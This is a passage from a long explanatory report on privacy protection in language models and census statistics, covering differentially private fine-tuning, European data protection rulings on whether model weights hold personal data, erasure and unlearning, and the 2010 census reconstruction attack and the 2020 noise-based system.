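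This may explain why the JetBrains result looks much better. Coding conventions recur throughout a company's software, while a fact about a new product may occur in only a few articles. Training with DP is therefore better suited to learning how a hospital writes its letters than to learning facts about a rare drug.

Standard measures can hide this loss. On the science articles, the private GPT-J often had better (lower) perplexity than the non-private one but made fewer supported claims. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an average improvement of 5.6% over seven other private methods, but it measures this by perplexity, so the result warrants caution. *Inner Momentum for Differentially Private Muon* (2026) instead measures how closely the output matched reference texts. Its refinement of Muon improved on the basic private version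 in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 0.5 to 2.6 points on a 100-point scale.

### Defences without a guarantee

Developers can also reduce memorization during fine-tuning without DP. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on data that included German hospital reports. In one test on discharge reports, DP reduced name leakage by over 60%, more than any other method. But training was unstable, results varied greatly between runs, and some models produced repetitive text. Training a finished model to prefer text with the names masked gave more consistent results. However, the researchers could attack the models only through prompts, so the names may still have been stored in the weights.

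Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, present a method that acts during training. It splits the data into two halves and trains a reference model on one. It then trains the main model on the other half and compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each token:

$$a_t = \ln p_{\text{main}}(x_t) - \ln p_{\text{ref}}(x_t)$$

If both models give the next word a probability of 60%, *a* is zero and training continues normally. If the main model gives the next digit of a phone number a probability of 60% and the reference model gives it 10%, *a* is about 1.8. The main model has probably learned that digit from a particular record. TRAP adds a penalty to the training loss:

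$$w \cdot \max(0,\; a_t - \tau)$$

The developer chooses the weight *w* and the threshold τ. Above the threshold, a weight of 1 stops the main model from learning the token any further, and a larger weight makes it unlearn the token.

In one experiment, 20 of 2,000 training examples contained a random four-digit number, and a model trained without a defence memorized those numbers almost perfectly. TRAP reduced memorization nearly to the level of an untrained model while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Differential privacy could reduce memorization that far only by making the prediction loss several times as large. On student essays and medical cases, reducing memorization to such low levels with differential privacy also removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

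This makes TRAP look much better than DP, but datasets this small are a poor setting for DP. TRAP also provides no guarantee, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to it. If a phone number occurs in both halves of the data, both models can learn it and TRAP won't penalize it. A hospital with a few thousand records might still prefer TRAP if it keeps the model in-house, but TRAP would be riskier for a model that anyone can download.

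### Who bears the loss

The developer pays for the extra computation, and users get less accurate answers. Users will rarely notice this when they ask for the capital of France, because it occurs in a huge number of training sequences. They are more likely to get a wrong answer about a small village or a rare disease. DP protects the people whose details are in the training data, many of whom may never use the model.

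DP can also make a model less accurate for small groups of people, much as noise in census tables matters more for small places. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 990 notes in English and 10 in Basque, in a single batch. The model already predicts English well, so the English notes have gradients of length *C*, while the Basque notes have gradients of length 10*C*. Clipping to length *C* leaves the English gradients unchanged but shortens the Basque ones by 90%. Together, the Basque notes can contribute at most 10*C* to the update, compared with 990*C* for the English notes, while the noise is equally strong in every direction. Noise that hardly affects what the model learns about English could therefore hide most of what it could have learned about Basque.

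Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov described such unequal losses in their 2019 paper *Differential privacy has disparate impact on model accuracy*. There is less evidence for large language models. The experiment with invented facts shows that the losses are greatest for rare information, but it counted facts rather than people, and Google has not published VaultGemma's scores by language or dialect.

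Training without DP also affects groups unequally. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of medical imaging models in which an attack barely beat chance on average but could identify some patients' records almost perfectly. Those patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups. If the hospital dropped DP to make its model more accurate for Basque speakers, those speakers' records would probably also be among the easiest to identify.

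## What data protection law asks, and what can be removed after training

Whether a developer has to accept these drawbacks depends partly on how the law treats the finished model. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable person, and it gives people a limited right to have that information corrected or erased. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to give out Ana Ruiz's phone number, but the model still has the number memorized. If the weights count in law as containing her number, the developer is holding her personal data and may have to remove it when she asks. If they don't, she can object only to the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

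### The European test for an anonymous model

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers have a good reason to claim that their models are anonymous. In 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, when such a claim is justified. The EDPB answered in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that authorities must assess each model individually.

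A model designed to supply personal data from its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous. For other models, the EDPB reasons that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. If someone can extract that data, the model isn't anonymous, even though its file contains only numbers.

A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. This must be true for every person whose data the developer used in training. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. They also have to consider what could happen if the model leaked.

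Refusals can help with only half of this test. The EDPB notes that measures applied to a model's output may make it harder to obtain data through queries without affecting the risk from someone with direct access to the model. A chatbot that always refused to give Ana's number might pass the part about queries and still fail the part about direct access. Direct access counts even when the developer keeps the weights private, although authorities may require different levels of testing for a public model and one that only a few employees can use.

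Training methods can help with both parts. The EDPB tells authorities to look at how the developer chose and filtered the training data, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy. No single method is decisive, and the opinion gives no figure for "insignificant" and no recommended ε. VaultGemma's guarantee would probably be enough for a phone number on a page that occurred once, but not on its own if the page occurred seven times. A scrubber's average recall wouldn't be enough either, because the test applies to each person.

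Developers also have to document their claim that a model is anonymous. Withstanding an attack is evidence only that the model resists that attack, and if an authority can't confirm that the developer took effective measures, it can find that the developer breached the duty to demonstrate compliance. But if a developer trained a model unlawfully and then made it anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier violation should not affect the model's later use.

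### Hamburg's argument that models hold no personal data

Five months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training adjusts the numerical relationships between such tokens. The authority argues that neither the tokens nor the relationships refer to a particular Mia Müller, whereas an IP address or a vehicle identification number points to a specific device or car. It concludes that storing a model is not processing personal data, and that people's rights of access, correction and erasure apply only to the input and output of the system around the model.

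This argument would also imply that text files can't contain personal data, since they consist of codes for single letters, none of which refers to anybody. Yet a file with Ana's name and number clearly contains her personal data. The HmbBfDI distinguishes models from encrypted files because no key can restore all the training data. That is true, but recovering Ana's phone number alone would be enough to compromise her privacy.

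The authority's point about effort is better. Under EU case law, information counts as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks take expertise and may be illegal in Germany. The HmbBfDI also points out that the $200 cost of the 2023 attack on ChatGPT covered only the queries, not the researchers' time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. But the researchers needed that text to prove that the model had memorized something, whereas someone who wants to reach Ana can check a number by calling it. In the 2026 Enron experiment, models also gave real email addresses in answer to ordinary questions.

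The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) proposed a middle position, in which a model contains only the few personal details that it memorized because they occurred often, and retrieving them takes the right prompt. Whether anyone is likely to enter such a prompt depends on the application. This position fits the technical evidence better than Hamburg's view, although models sometimes memorize text that appears only once in their training data.

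Hamburg's authority may have since changed its position. In May 2025, Meta was about to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts from European adults. The HmbBfDI's notice to users, *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), describes training data as "irrevocably incorporated" into models and warns that an objection affects only future training. This doesn't quite contradict the earlier paper, since data can influence the weights without being legally present in them. But according to Pesch's *AI hot mess*, the Hamburg commissioner abandoned the 2024 position at a court hearing in Cologne that month. Pesch, a law professor at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, relies on two people who attended, one of them involved on the side suing Meta. The official minutes don't record what the commissioner said. The court allowed Meta to go ahead with the training.

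### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

Other German officials have moved towards the EDPB's view. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, a January 2026 presentation by Bortnikov and Gosten of the federal data protection authority, describes personal data as present in language models in abstract form, though not word for word. In a 2025 resolution, the DSK, the joint conference of the German data protection authorities, had listed operations on memorized data as a possible subject for new legislation.

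France's data protection authority, the CNIL, explains in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) that the GDPR can apply to a model even when it does not apply to the use of a chatbot built on that model. For that use to be exempt, the developer would have to show that even a malicious user could not gain access to the model itself, and that attacks on the complete system were very unlikely to yield personal data. Output filters could therefore have legal value for a hosted chatbot, but not for a model that people can download. After a serious leak, the CNIL may require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

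The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted as a draft in July, suggest a similar conclusion. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, following a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. For a language model, this could mean the developer holds Ana's personal data while a customer who can only send queries does not. The consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final version may differ.

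### The case for regulating only disclosure

In *LLMs Are Not Databases* (2026), the International Center for Law and Economics, a US research organization, argued that privacy law should regulate what a model discloses rather than its weights. The argument is about US law, so it doesn't show that the EDPB has misread the GDPR.

ICLE argues that a model contains probabilities rather than records that someone can look up, and that it rarely reproduces its training text. ICLE also considers memorization a poor measure of harm, because a model can reproduce a software licence without affecting anyone's privacy, or reveal a private fact without copying any text. It adds that US privacy statutes mostly apply to particular organizations, such as hospitals and credit agencies, when they disclose, misuse or fail to protect identifiable information. ICLE fears that treating weights as stored records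 would push developers to restrict useful models to prevent rare harms.

The low overall rate of memorization is less reassuring than it sounds, because ICLE itself lists phone numbers and addresses among the kinds of text that models memorize disproportionately. Still, a phone number that stays in the weights does Ana no harm.

The larger problem is that people can copy and retrain a model's weights. A rule about outputs works reasonably well while one company runs the model and can filter every reply. Once people can download the model, the company can no longer filter its replies, and any disclosure may happen on a private computer where no regulator will see it.

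The disclosure approach could be extended to treat the release of such weights as a failure to protect the data. That might work against a hospital that published a model fine-tuned on its patients' notes, because US health privacy law binds hospitals. It would not work against most developers of general-purpose models because, as ICLE points out, the same law generally doesn't apply to them, even if their web data includes health information.

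### Following an erasure request

The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) covers what a developer should do when someone finds that its chatbot gives out their private number and asks for the number to be erased.

The developer first has to find out where the number came from. It usually can't look up a person in the weights, so Ana may have to send the prompts that produced her number or the address of a page that contains it. If the developer still has the training data, it can search that data for the number and then test the model. If the chatbot found the number through a web search, changing the model won't help. If the tests are inconclusive, the CNIL recommends telling her that the model may have memorized her data. The developer normally has a month to respond, or up to three months if the request is complex.

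Deleting the number from the stored training data is fairly simple, but it protects Ana only in models trained afterwards. For the existing chatbot, the quickest response is a name block or another output filter. The CNIL prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data over a blacklist of people who have asked for erasure. A blacklist must itself be protected, and it can reveal who is on it, as ChatGPT's name blocks did.

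The developer could also train the model to refuse requests for her number. This would be a weak response on its own, because the CNIL accepts filtering only if people can't bypass it, and finds that the most robust measures are applied outside the model.

A filter may be the only practical remedy for an invented accusation, like the one ChatGPT generated about Brian Hood. The CNIL considers the harm from such false statements a reason to act on a request.

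### How unlearning works

Unlearning is further training meant to remove specific content from a finished model. One common form reverses ordinary training by making the digits of Ana's number less probable after her name, while continuing to train on other text so that the model doesn't lose its general abilities. The program adjusts the weights to minimize

$$\log q(\text{text to remove}) - \lambda \log q(\text{text to keep})$$

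where *q* is the probability that the model assigns and λ sets how much weight to give the second goal. If λ is too low, the model gets worse at everything. If it is too high, the number may survive.

Knowing when to stop unlearning is hard. Stopping too early leaves the number hidden in the model. But if unlearning makes the true last four digits far less probable than random ones, someone with the weights could compare the probabilities of all 10,000 possible endings and notice that one is suspiciously low.

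Some other methods estimate how much a record influenced each weight and try to reverse that influence. Others train the model on deliberately wrong answers. *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025), a report written for the EDPB, calls all of these approximate unlearning because they reduce the data's influence without guaranteeing that the data is gone.

Exact unlearning requires preparation. In a method called SISA, the developer divides the training data into separate shards, trains a model on each and combines their predictions. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 equal shards, one request means redoing 5% of the training. If requests fall on shards at random, the expected share after *k* requests is

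$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{20}\right)^{k}$$

which reaches 95% after 60 requests. The developer can reduce this by putting the data that people are most likely to want deleted in the same shard. But if pages in every shard contain Ana's number, her request alone requires retraining them all. SISA also can't help with a model that the developer has already trained in the ordinary way.

### Testing whether the data is gone

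Testers usually check that the model now does badly on the removed data and still does well on everything else. They may also run membership inference and treat a result near 50%, no better than chance, as success. Shrishak considers the membership inference test unreliable because a well-trained model may resist membership inference to begin with, and would then pass without any unlearning.

Comparing the model with one retrained from scratch has problems too. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. Models trained on entirely different data can also end up with similar weights, so similarity to a retrained model doesn't prove that the record is gone.

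These tests can also miss content that later comes back. Fine-tuning brought back seemingly forgotten addresses in the Janus experiment, and Duan and colleagues saw passages reappear during later training. Neither experiment involved deliberate unlearning, so they don't show how often a particular method fails. But they do show that getting no answer when asking an unlearned model for Ana's number is little evidence that the number is gone. A better test would fine-tune the model on other people's details and on unrelated material, then ask for Ana's number again.

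Removing one person's data can also affect others. Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, warns that unlearning may make the remaining data easier to extract. Borkar and colleagues saw a similar effect when they deleted email addresses and retrained the model. Pesch rejects developers' claims that unlearning is impossible, calling it merely costly, but accepts that a filter may sometimes serve people better.

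### Retraining without the number

The CNIL considers retraining the most effective response. The developer has to find every copy of Ana's number in the training data, including those on pages that deduplication would not match, then train a new model on what remains. Retraining a large model for each request would be extremely expensive, so the developer may handle many requests together and use a filter in the meantime. It also has to get users to switch to the new version, by contract if necessary, though a contract won't recover copies that strangers have already downloaded.

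Developers don't always have to go this far. In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model that gives correct information about public offices. The developer can in principle refuse because retraining would cost so much. In another, a model for insurers reveals how much a customer received for a claim, and the developer must in principle find a solution. Ana's case resembles both. Her number is private, but the model may be very expensive to retrain, so a robust filter is a likely compromise.

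The possible responses would probably fare as follows under the two readings of the law:

| Response | If the law covers only inputs and outputs | If the weights can contain personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Name block or other filter | Enough if the number can't get through | Acceptable if it is robust and retraining would be disproportionate |
| Trained refusal | Enough only if rewording the request doesn't defeat it | Not enough alone, because the number is still latent |
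| Approximate unlearning | Enough if the number no longer appears | Enough only if thorough tests show that extraction is very unlikely |
| Retraining without the number | More than the law requires | Enough once the new model has replaced the old one |

Differential privacy doesn't remove the need for erasure, because each record still has a small influence on the model. Shrishak describes a way to combine the two. When Ana asks for erasure, the developer deletes her record from the stored data but keeps using the model. After enough requests, the developer replaces the model with one trained with differential privacy on the remaining data. Until then, the old model's privacy guarantee limits what it can reveal about her record.

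## How published census tables gave back individual answers

The US Census Bureau, which counts the population every ten years, has faced a similar problem for decades. It has to publish tables detailed enough to be useful without revealing anyone's answers. Officials use the tables to divide House of Representatives seats among the states and to draw voting districts. From the 2010 census, the Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about 308.7 million people, nearly 500 per person.

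The confidentiality rule in Section 9 of Title 13 of the US Code, reproduced on the U.S. Census Bureau's *Title 13* page, forbids any publication from which a reader could identify "the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual". An employee who discloses such data faces a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Section 9 sets no threshold for how certain a reader has to be before the data count as identified, and much of the later dispute was about that threshold.

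### Suppression, coarsening and swapping

The simplest method of disclosure avoidance that statistical agencies use is suppression, which means leaving a figure out. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) gives the example of a small county with one brewery. The number of brewery workers is that firm's own answer, so the Census Bureau can't publish it. If there are two breweries, each owner can subtract their own staff from the total and work out how many people the other employs.

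Suppressing one figure doesn't help if readers can calculate it from others. Suppose a town has a brewery and a bottling company. If the agency withholds the brewery's staff count but publishes 17 workers for the two firms together and 5 for the bottling company, anyone can work out that the brewery has 12. The agency has to withhold a second figure, which is called complementary suppression. A chatbot's refusal has the same weakness, because answers to other questions may still lead to the same information.

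Coarsening means publishing less detail, by rounding figures, merging categories or giving ranges. In most of its 2010 tables for small areas, the Bureau put people in age groups such as 25 to 29.

In the 1970 and 1980 censuses, the Bureau left out certain tables for places with few people or households. Officials can't draw voting districts of equal population if the tables for some blocks are missing, and this problem was one of the main reasons the Bureau switched to swapping in 1990.

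Swapping exchanges the locations of similar households before the Bureau makes its tables. The Bureau was more likely to swap households that stood out from their neighbours. In the 2010 data, it swapped a white couple living on Liberty Island, New York, with an Asian household, according to PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census*. The tables therefore placed an Asian household on the island.

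The Bureau kept the details of its swapping secret. In *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*, Bailie, Gong and Meng (2025) describe the usual justification as plausible deniability, meaning that nobody can be sure a record describes the people who live at that location, because any household might have been moved. They also prove that a simplified version of swapping satisfies a form of differential privacy. However, the guarantee covers only what someone could learn beyond the many totals that swapping leaves exact, and those totals can reveal so much that the guarantee is worthless.

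Damien Desfontaines points out in *Demystifying the US Census Bureau's reconstruction attack* that swapping also makes neighbourhoods look more uniform than they are, because it often moves members of local minorities. Researchers couldn't correct for this distortion without knowing how the Bureau had swapped the records.

### Four businesses and five totals

Several totals can reveal individual answers even if each one seems safe. In another of Dwork's examples, a county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company are publicly owned. The agency publishes five totals, each covering two businesses. With invented staff numbers, they might be:

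| Businesses included | Workers |
|---|---|
| Both in North Bend | 17 |
| Both in South Bend | 27 |
| Both breweries | 32 |
| Both bottling companies | 12 |
| Both publicly owned firms | 19 |

Adding the brewery total to the publicly owned total counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend business once. Subtracting the South Bend total leaves twice the staff of the North Bend brewery, so that brewery has

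$$\frac{32 + 19 - 27}{2} = 12$$

workers. The North Bend bottling company must then have 17 − 12 = 5, the South Bend brewery 32 − 12 = 20, and the South Bend bottling company 19 − 12 = 7.

Without the total for publicly owned firms, a reader could have worked out only that the North Bend brewery had between 6 and 16 workers, assuming every business has at least one. An agency therefore can't judge whether a total is safe to publish without considering everything else it publishes. The National Academies' *Toward a 21st Century National Data Infrastructure* (2024) makes the same point about official statistics in general, that every published result adds to the risk and that enough results together can be used to reconstruct the data behind them.

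Rounding the totals to the nearest five would help, but a reader could still work out that the brewery has between 10 and 15 workers. Additional rounded totals could narrow the range further. If random noise instead changed the three totals in the calculation to 34, 18 and 25, the result would be 13.5, and a reader couldn't tell whether that was too high or too low.

### Reconstructing the 2010 census records

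In 2010, the Bureau treated tables as much safer than individual records. It considered its file of swapped records confidential and published only a 10% sample, which named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. But it made tables from the same file for census blocks, the smallest areas in the census, some of which had only one resident.

In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested whether outsiders could reconstruct individual records from the published tables. In the final version, from 2025, they used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct each person's census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, which in the census means whether someone is Hispanic.

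Recovering a person's answers takes no computation for one block in Yankton, South Dakota. One table shows a single resident, who is white. The table of white residents by sex and age shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third table shows that he isn't Hispanic. Together, the tables give his full record.

Larger blocks pose a bigger version of the brewery puzzle. Each published count is an equation that the unknown records have to satisfy, and the researchers used commercial software to find a set of records that satisfied them all. The software then searched for the set that differed most from the first but would produce the same tables. If no other set existed, the reconstruction had to be exact. An attacker can run this check without seeing any confidential data.

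The reconstruction was exact for 70% of inhabited blocks, which had 97 million residents. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could be wrong on any of the five facts. These results use 38 age groups, with single years up to 21 and wider ranges after that. An earlier version of the study, which left out two of the race tables, was exact for only 83 million people, so adding more tables would probably increase the number again.

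These reconstructions exactly copy the swapped records, which don't always match people's original answers. When the researchers compared the reconstruction with the original answers, 91.9% of records matched by age group, but only 46.6% matched by exact age. In blocks with fewer than ten people, 74.0% matched by age group, because swapping had changed more of the records there.

### Adding names to the records

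The reconstructed records have no names. To add them, Abowd and colleagues simulated an attacker with a list of people's names, addresses, sexes and ages. The attacker looks for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age as a person on the list, then assumes that the person has the record's race and ethnicity. The researchers checked these inferences against the confidential census answers.

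They used two lists. One came from commercial data that the Bureau had bought around 2010, much of which didn't match the census. The other came from the census itself and represented an attacker with very accurate information. They compared the attack with two ways of guessing from a block's overall make-up:

| Method | Correct with commercial list | Correct with census list |
|---|---|---|
| Use the reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% |
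| Guess the block's most common race and ethnicity | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| Guess at random, in proportion to the block's population | 39.9% | 66.3% |

Across the whole population, the attack was hardly better than guessing the most common group, and with commercial data it was worse.

The researchers argue that a correct inference about someone breaches confidentiality only if it could not be made without that person's own answer. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as white in 2020, so anyone can guess a resident's race with high confidence. The guess would be just as good if that resident had never answered the census. Differential privacy uses a similar comparison, because it limits how much one record can change the results.

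The guessing methods fail for people who differ from their neighbours. In a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, guessing that everyone is white is right 90% of the time but always wrong about the Asian resident. The researchers therefore looked at people in exactly reconstructed blocks whose race or ethnicity was not the most common in their block and who were the only person there of their sex and age group.

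There were 3.36 million such people. With the census list, the attack found a matching record for 2.42 million of them and got the race and ethnicity right for 2.30 million, or 95.2% of those it matched. Guessing the most common group was right for 2.5%, and guessing in proportion to group size was right for 20.2%. According to the paper's abstract, an attacker could make correct inferences about 3.4 million people with 95% accuracy, but the 3.4 million includes more than 900,000 people the attack did not match. With the commercial list, the accuracy was almost the same, but the attack was right about only 560,000 people.

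### Would guessing have worked as well?

The Bureau published early results of the attack before it had compared them with guessing. It reported that 46.48% of the reconstructed records matched someone in the same block on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, asked how many matches would occur by chance.

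They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people whose ages and sexes followed the national distribution. They then drew 10,000 random combinations of age and sex and looked for each one in every block. On average, they found someone who matched 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right for 77.8% of people, so the expected rate for all four characteristics was

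$$0.526 \times 0.778 = 0.409$$

or 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's result. The Bureau had also found more matches in large blocks than in small ones. This looked suspicious, because small blocks should be easier to reconstruct, while large ones are more likely to contain a match by chance.

Abowd and colleagues object that the simulation let many random records match the same person, whereas the Bureau's method used each person only once. If a block has one woman aged 30, ten random records of 30-year-old women should count as one match, not ten. That is a fair criticism of the 40.9%, but the Bureau's own comparison with guessing later supported the broader point that national match rates reveal little about whether the tables exposed anyone. Luo and colleagues raised a similar objection to reported leaks from language models, many of which could have been good guesses.

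Chance is a much weaker explanation for the matches in small blocks and among minorities. In blocks with fewer than ten people, Ruggles and Van Riper's random guesses matched on age and sex only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau's records matched on all four characteristics just over 20% of the time. Chance also can't explain the exact reconstructions, because the researchers showed that no other set of records would fit the tables.

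Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, guessed that everyone had the most common race and ethnicity in their block, using a version of the 2010 data that the Bureau had protected with noise. These guesses were 75% accurate for 98% of people and required only their addresses. The Bureau's attack had the same accuracy for 85% of people and also required their age and sex.

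Francis concludes that either the noise failed to protect people or this kind of inference is not a breach. The second is more likely, because the Bureau intends its tables to show the make-up of each block. Abowd and colleagues agree that such inferences are harmless, so the dispute is about whether the attack revealed anything more. Francis asked the Bureau for cases where it did. The final study reports 2.3 million such cases, and guessing the most common group would be wrong in nearly all of them.

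### Whether a match identifies anyone

Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, accept that outsiders can reconstruct most of the records but deny that this identifies people. They point out that nobody has documented a case of a person being identified from US census tables. This is a good reason to doubt that such attacks are common, though a company that used one to improve its marketing data would have little reason to announce it.

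They also show that reconstruction is often simple arithmetic. In one Manhattan block, the tables list 44 white women aged 22 to 24, of whom 43 are not Hispanic, so the other must be Hispanic. They say that anyone could combine tables this way to reconstruct the records of every resident in 88% of inhabited blocks. They argue that the Bureau could hardly have missed such a simple method in 2010, and therefore reject its explanation that advances in technology had made swapping unsafe.

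This is a strong criticism of the Bureau's explanation, but it makes the privacy problem worse because, as Abowd and colleagues note, more people can carry out an easier attack. Muralidhar and Ruggles reply that the attacker recovers only swapped records, so vulnerable people are still protected. But the attack was right about 2.3 million of the 3.36 million people in the most vulnerable group, so swapping failed to protect about two-thirds of them.

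Their best objection is to how the Bureau counted matches. Suppose a block has ten women aged 22 to 24, all white and not Hispanic. The ten reconstructed records are identical, so the program assigns the ten names to them at random. The Bureau then confirms each match by checking an identity number and the person's characteristics against the census. But the identity number came from the list of names, not from the reconstruction, and the women all have the same characteristics. So all ten matches count as confirmed, even though the attack hasn't distinguished any of the women from the others.

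Muralidhar and Ruggles calculate that only 17.4% of people are unique by sex and age group, so most matches must be random. Abowd and colleagues report that 44% are unique within their block, but they count people as unique if either their exact age or their age group sets them apart. By either figure, most people aren't unique, so the national totals of 68 million and 208 million confirmed matches are far higher than the number of people the attack singled out.

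The objection doesn't apply to the 2.3 million people. Each was the only person of their sex and age group in the block, so the program made no random choice. The race and ethnicity came from the census tables, not from the list of names, and the researchers checked them against each person's own answers.

An attacker can tell from the tables alone which blocks can be reconstructed exactly and which records in them are unusual, but not which of those records the Bureau swapped. This partly answers Ruggles and Van Riper, who had also argued that an attacker couldn't know which inferences were right. The researchers needed confidential answers to show that 95% of the inferences were correct. An outsider would have needed a smaller sample of known answers to estimate that rate, but can now rely on the Bureau's published figure.

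How much harm such an attack could do is less clear. Ruggles and Van Riper consider the census answers not very sensitive and note that many are available from voter registrations or property records. Abowd and colleagues reply that tables about households might reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more residents than a lease allows. But they haven't reconstructed households, and Muralidhar and Ruggles expect many arrangements to fit the household tables. So far, the study has shown only that outsiders could infer race and ethnicity. That may be enough to breach Title 13, which doesn't exempt answers most people would consider harmless.

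### How the alternatives performed

Abowd and colleagues also applied other protections to the 2010 answers and repeated the attack. These are the results for the 3.36 million most vulnerable people when the attacker had the census list:

| Protection | People whose race and ethnicity the attack got right | Share of matches that were right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.36 million | 100% |
| The swapping used in 2010 | 2.30 million | 95.2% |
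| Swapping 5% of homes | 3.11 million | 97.4% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 1.57 million | 77.9% |
| The differential privacy system built for 2020 | 0.15 million | 21.8% |

With differential privacy, the attack was about as accurate as guessing in proportion to the block's population. Swapping half of all homes still left the attack right about three times in four, and made most statistics far less accurate than differential privacy did. Swapping 5% of homes kept the tables about as accurate as the published ones but protected fewer people than the real 2010 swapping did, probably because the 5% swap didn't concentrate on small blocks.

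Suppression would have made the tables useless for drawing voting districts. Under the 1980 rules, the Bureau would have had to withhold up to 87.7% of the block-level tables made for that purpose. The rules also didn't include complementary suppression, so people might still have been able to calculate the missing figures.

All the researchers were Bureau employees or contractors at the time, and the Bureau had announced its move to differential privacy before it published the comparison. They also tested only two new swapping rates, neither of which focused on small blocks. Swapping 20% of homes, for example, and choosing mainly people who stood out from their neighbours might have protected more of them with less damage to the tables. The results are therefore stronger evidence against returning to the swapping of 2010 than against every possible form of swapping.

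## Noise in the 2020 census, the disputes over it and the ban of 2026

For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with a program called TopDown, which adds random noise to the counts and then adjusts the results to look like ordinary census tables. This gave the census a differential privacy guarantee but made the published population of most small areas slightly wrong. Demographers, tribes and the state of Alabama objected. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned noise from all the Bureau's new statistics.

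### From noisy counts to finished tables

TopDown covers six levels of geography: the nation, states, counties, tracts (areas of about 4,000 people), block groups and blocks. For the redistricting file, which states use to draw voting districts, it sorts people by race (63 combinations), whether they are Hispanic, whether they are old enough to vote and housing (eight types). That makes 2,016 categories, most of which are empty in any one block.

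*Census TopDown* (Cohen, Duchin and colleagues, 2021) describes the program's two stages. The program first counts people at each geographic level separately and adds random noise to each count. It then works down from the nation to the blocks, replacing the noisy counts with the closest non-negative whole numbers that add up correctly. The Bureau kept each state's total population exact, because those totals determine how many House seats each state gets. It also kept the number of homes in each block exact.

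Suppose the program has already settled on 100 people for a block group with three blocks. With invented numbers, the second stage might look like this:

| Block | True count | Noisy count | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 58 | 59 |
| B | 37 | 40 | 41 |
| C | 3 | −5 | 0 |
| **Total** | 100 | 93 | 100 |

The program can't publish −5 residents, so it sets block C to 0. The total is then two short of 100, so the program adds one person each to A and B. These changes bring A and C closer to the truth but move B further away.

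These adjustments don't cancel out over many blocks. If the noise in block C had been +8 instead of −8, the program would have subtracted three people from each block and ended with 55, 37 and 8. Block C's average over the two cases is 4, above its true count of 3. Very small blocks therefore tend to gain people, and larger ones lose some because the total is fixed.

The Bureau also has to divide the privacy budget, the total ε, among the levels and tables. With simple Laplace noise, an ε of 6 split equally among the six levels would give each level an ε of 1 and an average error of one person per count. If blocks got only 0.1, their average error would be 10. The final system used bell-curve noise, which needs different accounting, but the Bureau still had to decide how to divide the budget.

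Errors at one level also affect the levels below. Cohen and colleagues worked out how with a simplified version of the program called ToyDown. If *n* areas make up a larger one, and *Lᵢ* is the noise in area *i*, its final error is

$$E_i = L_i + \frac{1}{n}\left(E_{\text{larger area}} - \sum_{j=1}^{n} L_j\right)$$

If the count for a block group with 25 blocks is 50 people too high, that error adds only two people to each block. The best split depends on which areas matter most to users, but an equal split worked well in tests for both large and small voting districts.

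### Why 19.61 is hard to compare with other values of ε

In June 2021 the Census Bureau set the final ε for the redistricting file at 19.61. Its *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* lists 17.14 of this for the tables about people and 2.47 for those about homes.

An ε of 19.61 allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of up to about 330 million. Steven Ruggles, a demographer who had criticized earlier versions of the system as too inaccurate, now objected that it would protect hardly anyone. "The inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless," he said, according to the Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool*.

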